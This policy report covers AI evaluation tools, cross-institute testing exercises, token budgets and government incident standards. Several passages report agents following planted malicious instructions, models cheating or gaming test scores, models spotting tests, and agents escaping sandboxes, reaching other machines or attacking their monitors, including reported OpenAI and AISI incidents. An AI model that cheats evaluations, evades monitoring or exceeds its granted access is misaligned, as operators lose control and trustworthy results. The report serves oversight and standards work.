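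There is much less evidence of use by frontier developers. The clearest cases are xAI's Cybench test and Anthropic's tool Petri. In Petri, one model, the auditor, draws another into simulated scenarios, and a third scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or flattery. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and also used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

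AISI then made Petri's public code a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Allaire founded, so that people would trust the results as independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now describes the tool as a collaboration with AISI's red team, with more than 170 starting scenarios. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and scaffold, because models often work out from artificial details that they are being tested. Only the developer is likely to have those for an unreleased product, so outsiders may be unable to run the most realistic version of the test without the developer's help.

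AISI also mentioned frontier companies among the contributors to Inspect in 2024, but the documented users are mostly nonprofits and government institutes that test other people's models. Public documents probably understate use inside companies, since anyone can download the program without telling AISI. But Apollo's reasons for hesitating apply most strongly to a large developer, which has more existing tests to convert, more specialised needs and less use for someone else's engineers. Voluntary reporting doesn't help much to show how widely companies use the program. The OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in its catalogue of AI tools, has a space for users to describe how they have applied the program, and nobody has filled it in.

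### Singapore's tools for companies that build on other people's models

Singapore instead aimed its tools at companies that build products on other developers' models. A bank that builds a chatbot on a model from OpenAI or Google didn't train that model and can't retrain it. It needs to know whether the chatbot, with the bank's own documents and instructions, gives customers wrong answers or leaks their data.

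AI Verify, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced in 2022, combines software tests with a checklist. A company gathers evidence on its procedures under 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, and runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and how well the system's decisions can be explained. The first version could test conventional prediction systems, such as those that score loan applications, but not generative AI. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 to fill that gap. It combines ready-made benchmarks and red-teaming in one program with a visual interface, so a company's staff can connect an application and test it without writing much code. AISI's Inspect, by contrast, is designed for users who are comfortable with Python.

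In early 2025 the authority and the AI Verify Foundation also ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers reported in May 2025 that companies first had to work out which risks mattered for their use, and that suitable test data seldom existed. They advised testers to check the intermediate steps inside an application as well as its final answers, and to be careful when using AI models to mark results.

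These lessons overlap with Inspect's experience, particularly on marking. But an Inspect user normally starts from an existing set of questions and changes the model and scaffold, while a company in Singapore's pilot started with a finished application and had to create much of the test around it. These tests are hard to share, because questions about one hospital's records are of little use to a bank. The pilot used volunteers and had no comparison group, so it is better evidence about what testing an application involves than about whether the applications became safer.

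### Who keeps the code working

AISI and Meridian Labs now develop Inspect. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests, has had more difficulty, and its finances are unusually well documented because its managers had to ask the public for money.

AISI started the library with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and a team at the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact. From January 2025 AISI paid Arcadia Impact to manage it. Volunteers wrote many of the tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) explains that the maintainers organised the volunteers in groups and gave priority to tests with research citations that were still hard enough to separate the leading models. Other contributors had small grants. According to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, one contributor planned two months of work, stayed for seven and had 56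 changes accepted, almost all to Inspect or Inspect Evals.

Each new test also adds maintenance work. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, asked for $50,000 to cover three months. Arcadia Impact had asked AISI for money to go from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but AISI's contract for September to November, worth £53,000 including value added tax, paid for 1.2. The managers calculated that answering bug reports and proposed changes promptly would take at least 68 hours of engineers' time, and they expected to have fewer than 45.

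The $50,000 came from private donors. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which uses the tool. He thought the library deserved hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from a larger funder.

The appeal describes the effects of too little upkeep. Users at AISI and CAISI reported that some tests crashed and others failed silently, for instance because nobody had noticed a badly configured tool or a model that was gaming the score. Many of the tests began as research code, and the people who wrote them never expected anyone to use them on a frontier model just before its release. Some users no longer trusted the library and checked each test themselves, repeating work that a shared library is supposed to save. Changing a test's solver, scorer or sandbox often meant editing its source code, even though Inspect is designed to make such changes easy.

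By September 2026 Generality Labs had taken over the library and begun accepting code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Other people can report a problem and upload the logs that demonstrate it. Anyone who writes a new test can add a listing that points to code they keep elsewhere. This should cut the maintainers' workload, but it leaves more of the upkeep to each test's author, and researchers have not reliably maintained their code.

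If AISI stopped paying for any of this, the licence would still let everybody keep the code they had, but that code depends on other companies' software, which keeps changing. AISI's release notes include a fix for a failure with newer versions of OpenAI's programming library. When the AI platform Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its libraries, some of the ready-made tests stopped working entirely. Arcadia Impact warned that tests can also start behaving differently without anyone noticing. This is worse than a crash, because a developer might be reassured by a falsely low score on a dangerous ability.

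If AISI stopped maintaining Inspect, some users would suffer more than others. METR already contributes to Inspect and runs its own platform on top of it, so it could probably maintain a copy. A frontier developer could easily do the same, but might keep its repairs to itself. Apollo switched to Inspect because it trusted AISI to maintain the software "for at least a few years", and it would face another difficult switch. A university group without engineers would be left with an old version that gradually stopped connecting to new models. Neglecting the sandboxes would be the most dangerous, since newer agents may be able to escape containers that held earlier ones.

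## Do test results stay comparable after each developer adapts the test?

When a developer adapts a public test to its own model, the score is usually a fairer measure of that model but harder to compare with other developers' scores. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, so a shared prompt can make one of them look weaker than it is. But if each tester writes a new prompt, a gap between two scores may come from the prompts instead of the models. Tools, computing budgets and marking raise the same problem. Some public bodies encourage adaptation anyway. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework that helps organisations build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones.

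Since 2024 the international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises in which several teams tested the same models and compared their findings. The exercises give a rough idea of how much a score can change when only the method differs.

### One model, three scores

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). By reading each other's code and logs, the teams traced the gap to the software that extracted the final answer from the model's output and to limits on the length of that output. After these problems were fixed, Singapore's score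 rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason first, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Because these differences were not mistakes to be fixed, the teams could only report the range of scores and explain how each one came about.

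For its next exercise, in February 2025, the network agreed on the prompts for a hacking test before anyone ran it. This saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Most of the exercise checked whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages, and members translated more than 6,000 prompts for it. Translation is also a kind of adaptation, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, warn that English names left in a translated prompt turn it into a mixture of two languages. They found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, but uneven translations may explain some of that gap.

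### Agents, data leaks and fraud

The third exercise tested agents, which gave the teams much more to vary. UK AISI announced it in July 2025 in *International joint testing exercise*, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave a full account the following January in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. They identify the models only by letter.

Singapore led the strand on data leaks and fraud. Two models, a larger closed one (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B), worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others gave it a harmless job but hid a malicious instruction in a file it would open. The rest were harmless requests with a hidden risk, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained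 a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so the agents sent no real money or messages.

Model A behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14 to 35 per cent. Results were slightly better in English overall, but Model B scored 24 per cent in English and 35 per cent in French.

These language gaps are hard to interpret because the teams had to translate computer code as well as text. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and an agent can't leak data through a broken tool. The Canadian institute, which handled Farsi, found that Model B scored 8 points higher on data leaks in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected safety in Farsi to fall as models became more capable. A developer that translated its own safety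 test could easily mistake the same weakness for good behaviour.

Marking added more uncertainty. People marked every task, and two other AI models judged the same transcripts. One AI judge disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the people. In one task the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. The human markers also sometimes disagreed with each other. Each result came from a single run, and a gap of two points between languages amounts to about three tasks.

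### Changing one setting at a time

The UK led the cybersecurity strand. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking puzzles. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per puzzle, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, tools for Linux commands and Python, and a fixed temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Each team then changed only one setting.

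Scores depended far more on the choice of test than on any setting. In the runs that compared prompts, Model E averaged 67.5 per cent on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench with the standard prompt. Two prompts with extra reasoning instructions lowered its Intercode score to about 62 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant in Seah and colleagues' analysis. Removing the Linux or Python tool had little effect because the models worked around the missing tool, for example by running Linux commands from inside a Python program.

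Only temperature had a clear effect. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions on Intercode, and its average score fell by about 39 per cent. The detailed analysis shows that Model F was barely affected, but the paper's closing summary swaps the two models. This small slip shows how easily even a careful joint report can match a setting with the wrong result.

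Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E used its whole budget on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, mostly repeating itself.

The teams also found faults in the tests themselves. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions named a file to open as "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py". This directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. A developer that quietly repaired such faults would get a higher score than one that ran the public version unchanged.

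How a tester counts repeated attempts can matter just as much. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. If it solves a puzzle on three of ten attempts, a tester who averages the attempts scores it 0.3, and a tester who counts any success as a solve scores it 1.

### What a bigger budget does

The finding about tokens did not hold for newer models. In March 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the most recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount.

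Bigger token budgets also change how fast AI seems to be improving. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best models could usually finish hacking tasks that take a skilled human up to about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and up to 14 hours when given 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend in these estimates was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

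The gains from a larger compute budget depend on the subject and on how large the usual budget already is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five tests outside hacking and measured how much scores rose when the budget went from the usual published level to a much larger one.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
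|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is shaky because it rests on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are smaller than the roughly 25 per cent in AISI's own summary because that summary starts from 1 million tokens, and testers usually allow far more.

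McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model got feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 when it didn't. Testing with feedback suits hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but a doctor with a difficult diagnosis seldom finds out so quickly.

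UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models cheating in hacking tests. Such cheating makes scores even harder to compare, because a tester who doesn't read the transcripts may count it as skill.

### One model, two budgets

In this invented example, a test has ten hacking tasks. A new model can solve nine of them, which would take 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20 and 40 million tokens. It can't solve the tenth at any budget. A tester who stops every attempt at 2.5 million tokens sees it solve four tasks, and one who allows 50 million sees it solve nine. An older model can solve five tasks, each with fewer than 2.5 million tokens, and extra tokens don't help it with the rest.

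| Token budget per task | New model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 40% | 50% |
| 10 million | 60% | 50% |
| 50 million | 90% | 50% |

With the smallest budget, the new model looks less capable than its predecessor. If its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 75 per cent of the tasks, the score with the larger budget requires them and the score with the smaller one doesn't. Both scores are correct, but the larger-budget score better indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the smaller-budget score what somebody could do cheaply.

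### Remedies and their costs

Testers can keep the tasks and marking fixed and let everyone choose how to get the best performance from a model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July, gives similar advice. It recommends that marking always be comparable, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

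When testers adapt a test, the score also reflects their skill and money, which favours a frontier developer over a university. A tester may also tune a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, which the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the rest for the final run. That works well for a large test, but Cybench has only 40 puzzles, so 8 to 12 would remain and one extra success would raise the score by 8 to 13 percentage points.

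McFadyen and colleagues would rather have testers report scores across a range of token budgets and compare models at equal budgets, which takes more computing. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, running AISI's 71 hacking puzzles five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. A national institute could easily pay that, but longer tasks need far more tokens, and people still have to read the transcripts.

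Publishing settings and logs makes differences easier to explain. The network wants testers to record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the exact version of the test code, and full transcripts from both the model and any AI judge. The host matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse. In the 2024 pilot, the teams solved the maths puzzle because they could read each other's logs, but this took weekly meetings between technical staff from three governments.

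Logs also reveal the questions, and logs from a weapons or hacking test may teach dangerous methods. The AI Security Institute reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive data and ways of getting past safeguards. That exception covers many of the tests governments care about most.

A public body can also run the same test, with the same set-up, on many models and publish the results. AISI did this in 2026 and found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. Developers can check their own adaptations against the published results. If a company's version of a test gives a public model a very different score from the published one, the adaptation has probably changed the test. The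 network recommends a similar check on a small sample before a full run. The main drawback is that one set-up won't suit every model equally well. The public body also needs a way to test models that companies haven't released.

The last remedy is to hide the questions, so that no developer can train a model on them. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed for this, called AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply private datasets and tasks, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. NIST plans to expand to hundreds of tasks, but it started with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). All three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), so the testbed did not yet measure dangerous abilities.

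Hidden tests also make errors harder to find. The teams found the wrong file name in Intercode because they could read the puzzle. When only the host can see the questions, only the host can find the mistakes, and a developer with a surprisingly low score has to trust that it is correct. The questions are also harder to keep secret if a model runs on its developer's own servers, because they have to pass through those servers.

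### What the institutes had agreed by July 2026

The network's members first listed their points of agreement in February 2026, after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. CAISI, the host, called the consensus "preliminary". According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that testers should state their purpose before they start, choose settings to match it, and report their methods clearly enough for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that testers should check transcripts, estimate uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures.

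The July guidance turned these principles into practical steps, but only for ready-made tests that software marks automatically. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is mainly for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, though developers can follow it too. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents or the interpretation of results. Scaffolds and budgets matter most in tests of agents, which network members planned to give particular attention in their next round of work.

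In February the members had also listed five questions they couldn't settle. By July, individual institutes had published their own answers to three of them. Singapore's institute covered how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it, Canada's covered what testers should share, and France's covered what to do first when money and time are short. The other two questions were whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, and how flexible a standard report template should be.

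The guidance also leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. The amount of computing can change scores even on simple question-and-answer tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, two testers could publish scores about 12 points apart for the same model if one kept to the usual token budget and the other used 5 million tokens.

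## How do government standards become company practice?

A government standard for AI usually describes an outcome, such as being able to switch a system off, and leaves each company to decide how to achieve it. The company then has to write a procedure, put someone in charge of it and fund it. Standards differ greatly in how much of this work they leave to the company, and in whether outsiders can check that it was done.

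### NIST's framework and its profiles

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed. The framework is voluntary, and it is general because it applies to any kind of AI in any industry. It divides the work into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, its training and who is responsible for what. Map covers what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing for those harms and tracking them over time. Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, dealing with them, and responding when something goes wrong. Govern applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects companies to repeat the cycle for as long as they use a system.

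The functions are divided into 72 short statements of outcomes. One of them, Manage 2.4, calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities for overriding or deactivating an AI system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. NIST leaves the company to decide what counts as inconsistent, who may switch the system off and how quickly.

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to settle small home insurance claims. Under Map, the insurer records that the agent should pay valid claims of up to £500 and pass everything else to a person. Under Measure, its staff check a large sample of the agent's decisions and find that they would have overturned 2 per cent. To meet Manage 2.4, the insurer writes a rule that staff must recheck 200 decisions every day. If they would overturn more than 12, the duty manager must switch the agent off within 15 minutes and send its claims to people. Only the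 head of claims can switch it back on.

The insurer chose the limit of 12 itself. Another insurer could choose 8, and both could truthfully say that they follow Manage 2.4. If the true error rate stays at 2 per cent, a limit of 12 will trip the switch by chance less than once in ten years, while a limit of 8 will do so roughly every seven weeks. If the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the limit of 12 will trip the switch on only about one day in five, and the limit of 8 on about two days in three.

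NIST makes its framework easier to apply through profiles, which adapt it to a sector, a technology or a single organisation. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, lists 12 risks that such systems create or make worse and just over 200 suggested actions. These actions are more concrete than the framework's 72 outcomes, but each company still chooses the ones it thinks are relevant. A company can also write profiles of how it works now and how it wants to work, then use the differences as a list of things to change.

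There is little measured evidence of how many companies seriously use the framework. NIST does not certify anyone against it, and users don't have to register or report, so the evidence is mainly companies' own statements that they follow it. Its effect on accidents is even harder to measure, because companies that adopt a voluntary framework were probably more careful to begin with. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies another reason to adopt it, by offering a legal defence to those that substantially follow the generative AI profile.

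Uptake is easier to count when companies have promised to publish something. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test their models for severe risks and respond to them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published one. That is a decent result for a voluntary promise, though the count can't show whether staff follow the policies.

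### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

Profiles come from NIST's older work on computer security. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, and in 2025 it rewrote its standard guidance on responding to security incidents as a profile of that framework (Nelson 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*). The ten practices that NIST and two security agencies issued on 16 October 2026 build on both documents. Many of the items have a code for an entry in the Cybersecurity Framework, so a security team that already uses the framework to organise its work can see where those items belong.

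The idea started with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for the government to build AI into existing doctrine on responding to incidents (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026 that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. One presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), included a section on how the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, shares information.

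CAISSI, the testing and standards centre within NIST, then wrote the practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, a NIST consortium's working group on agents, commented on them. NIST planned for that group to bring together organisations that develop and test highly capable agents on long tasks, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. So at least some of the organisations the practices address probably had a chance to comment.

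*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a new kind of event, the "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's term for AI). Unlike an ordinary security incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, an SI control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, or the controls that keep people in charge.

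Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug inside a sandbox. It would be a control incident if the agent found a password that an engineer had left in a file, logged in to another of the company's computers and copied the answer to its task. If the agent did this because an attacker had hidden an instruction in a web page, the agencies would count the action as instructed and wouldn't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. If the password had expired and the login failed, it was presumably a near-miss, which the agencies define as an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. If the agent only remarked on the password and moved on, the developer has to decide for itself how to classify the event.

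The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Before a run, developers should give agents only the access they need, discard computing infrastructure after one use where possible, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". During the run, they should watch the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They should plant canaries, which are bait that only an agent outside its permitted area would touch. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies warn that text from a model may contain an attack on whatever is monitoring it.

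After an incident, the developer should stop the affected agent automatically, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might share the misbehaving model's faults. Before restarting, the developer can replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, training the model against whatever the monitor caught may teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor can't see. The agencies therefore want a recovery that avoids this and doesn't reinforce the original behaviour. The last three practices cover telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

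### What the developer still has to decide

The agencies kept the practices loose partly because they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. A developer that wants to follow the practices still has to work out many of those details itself.

| What the agencies recommend | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|
| Score the severity of incidents and near-misses | The scale, and what happens at each level |
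| Limit network access to a strict list of permitted addresses "where possible" | Which addresses, and when a list is not possible |
| Start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk | Who signs, and how much risk is too much |
| Preserve model weights and logs as far as an investigation needs them | How long to keep them, and how to square this with privacy rules |
| Share near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily | Which ones to share, how soon and in how much detail |

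Severity matters most because other decisions depend on it. NIST, NSA and CISA say that an incident's severity may determine which practices apply, but they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, one developer may record an event as a minor near-miss while another would record it as a serious incident, so readers will learn little from comparing their published totals.

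National Law Review advises companies to check their supplier contracts for confidentiality clauses that might forbid sharing timelines and transcripts with everyone involved, as the agencies want developers to do. The agencies leave open whether a company can keep its internal investigation out of court. A company that fears a lawsuit may prefer to run the investigation through its lawyers. This would protect the company but might leave other developers less to learn from.

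### When companies move first

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. On 29 September, 17 days before the agencies published their guidelines, OpenAI published its own. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company recommended three practices that also appear in some form on the agencies' list: attacking its own sandboxes to find gaps, storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and pausing a run automatically when a live monitor detects misbehaviour.

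In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it restructured its research systems so that the computers used for training have no internet connection, and that it had teams of its strongest models try to get out. It attributes these changes to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI may also have learned from officials, but the dates and its own explanation suggest that the incident mattered more than their guidance.

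OpenAI's rule on internet access during training is stricter than the agencies' rule, which allows access to a list of permitted addresses. A frontier developer that has just had a serious accident may therefore find little in a government document that it isn't already doing. A university or a smaller company could save months by following the agencies' ten practices. The agencies add most on dealing with outsiders. Three of their practices concern reporting, which a company has less reason to develop on its own, while OpenAI built its September guidelines around alignment training, containment and monitoring.

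The agencies were fast by the standards of government guidance, publishing five months after the workshop and 15 months after the Action Plan. NIST published its main incident guidance in 2004 and revised it in 2012 and 2025. MeriTalk reports that NIST now plans another revision, with one part on security incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. The agency also wants to find out how companies should change their logging. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the questions the agency still has to clarify.

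NIST issued a short voluntary list quickly and left the fuller guidance for later. This seems the right order when models change every few months, but the most precise guidance then comes last. The head of Britain's AI Security Institute similarly said in March 2025 that nobody should expect mature standards for today's AI applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

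### Britain's plan for best practice

Four days before the American agencies published their list, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a plan for technical best practice. The Prime Minister had promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argued that AI progress had outpaced several practices that companies use to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development. Britain's approach has a gap here because it has concentrated on testing models shortly before release.

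AISI wants to work out new practices and controls with developers and other technical bodies, including CAISSI. Companies take part by choice. If the practices work well, they could later inform formal technical standards, which committees at bodies such as the British Standards Institution write by consensus. As in the American plan, practice comes first and the formal text afterwards, but AISI will try to settle the practices jointly with companies, while the American agencies wrote a text and took comments. Joint work might produce practices that engineers use, but it also gives companies more chances to keep out anything they find expensive.

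After its AI agents acted against real people in a hacking test, AISI paused its riskiest tests. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests live, and rethink how it designs the tests and their environments. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which it published partly to help others doing similar work.

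The episode also shows why a rule that sounds obvious can be hard to adopt. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Cutting that access makes a test safer but less informative about what an attacker could do. Training has little or none of this problem, which is probably why OpenAI could disconnect its training computers. A single rule for both training and evaluation would therefore suit one of them badly.

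The government turned to legislation as well as cooperation. On the day AISI published its plan, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near-misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that the success of such a scheme will depend on which organisations it covers and what counts as "frontier". If Parliament makes near-misses reportable by law, the term will need a tighter definition than the American agencies gave it.

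### Where the law came before the standards

The European Union began with legislation. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on anyone who sells AI for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. The duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the details.

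A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a set for the AI Act. Committees of experts draft the text, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

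Following the standard remains optional. A company that sells software for sorting job applications could measure accuracy in its own way and defend the method to a regulator, but it would have to pay engineers and lawyers to argue that the method is good enough, and the regulator might still disagree. With a harmonised standard, the company can run the prescribed checks and keep the records. The presumption of conformity gives a voluntary document a legal value that NIST's framework doesn't have in most places, so companies have a strong reason to wait for the standard before they do the work.

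The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. By then CEN and CENELEC had adopted emergency measures to shorten their procedures, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so even on the new timetable companies would have had to comply before the main standards were ready.

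Part of the delay arose because the committees couldn't simply adopt the existing international standards for managing AI risk. Those standards mostly treat risk as a threat to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committees also work by consensus, which is slow when hundreds of experts take part, and large companies can afford to send more experts than anyone else.

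In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until the standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. The amending law took effect in late July 2026, days before the duties were originally due to begin.

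The Commission's main argument for the delay was that the standards were not ready. Several member states had also not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules, and many companies had lobbied for more time. It is hard to say how much each of these counted. But even supporters of the Act found the argument about standards hard to answer, since it seems unfair to penalise a company for breaching a requirement that nobody has yet explained. A law that depends on voluntary standards can be delayed when the committee writing them misses its deadline.

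Fixed dates bring back some of the original problem, because if the standards slip again, companies will face the duties without them unless lawmakers grant another postponement. But fixed dates also mean that nobody gains automatically from slow committee work, as they would have until the final deadline under the Commission's first proposal.

### A code that companies fit to their own frameworks

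For general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini, the EU used a faster process. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, with comments from developers, academics and campaigners, and published it in July 2025, three weeks before the duties for these models began. By August, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it and Meta had declined, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*.

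The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most powerful models, asks each signatory to write a framework setting out the severe risks it will look for, the capability levels that would concern it, the safeguards it will add at each level and how much remaining risk it considers acceptable. Several companies had been voluntarily publishing policies like this since September 2023, as METR notes, so some signatories could start from a document they already had. This probably helped the Code spread quickly. Letting companies write their own frameworks also left the most important decision, how much risk is too much, largely with them.

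Companies can change their frameworks when following them becomes inconvenient. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. However, ARI campaigns for binding federal rules, and a company might have good reasons to revise a policy written for older models. The Code makes such changes harder to hide from the regulator. Signatories must record how and why they changed their framework, and send the EU AI Office the framework and a report on each model the chapter covers.

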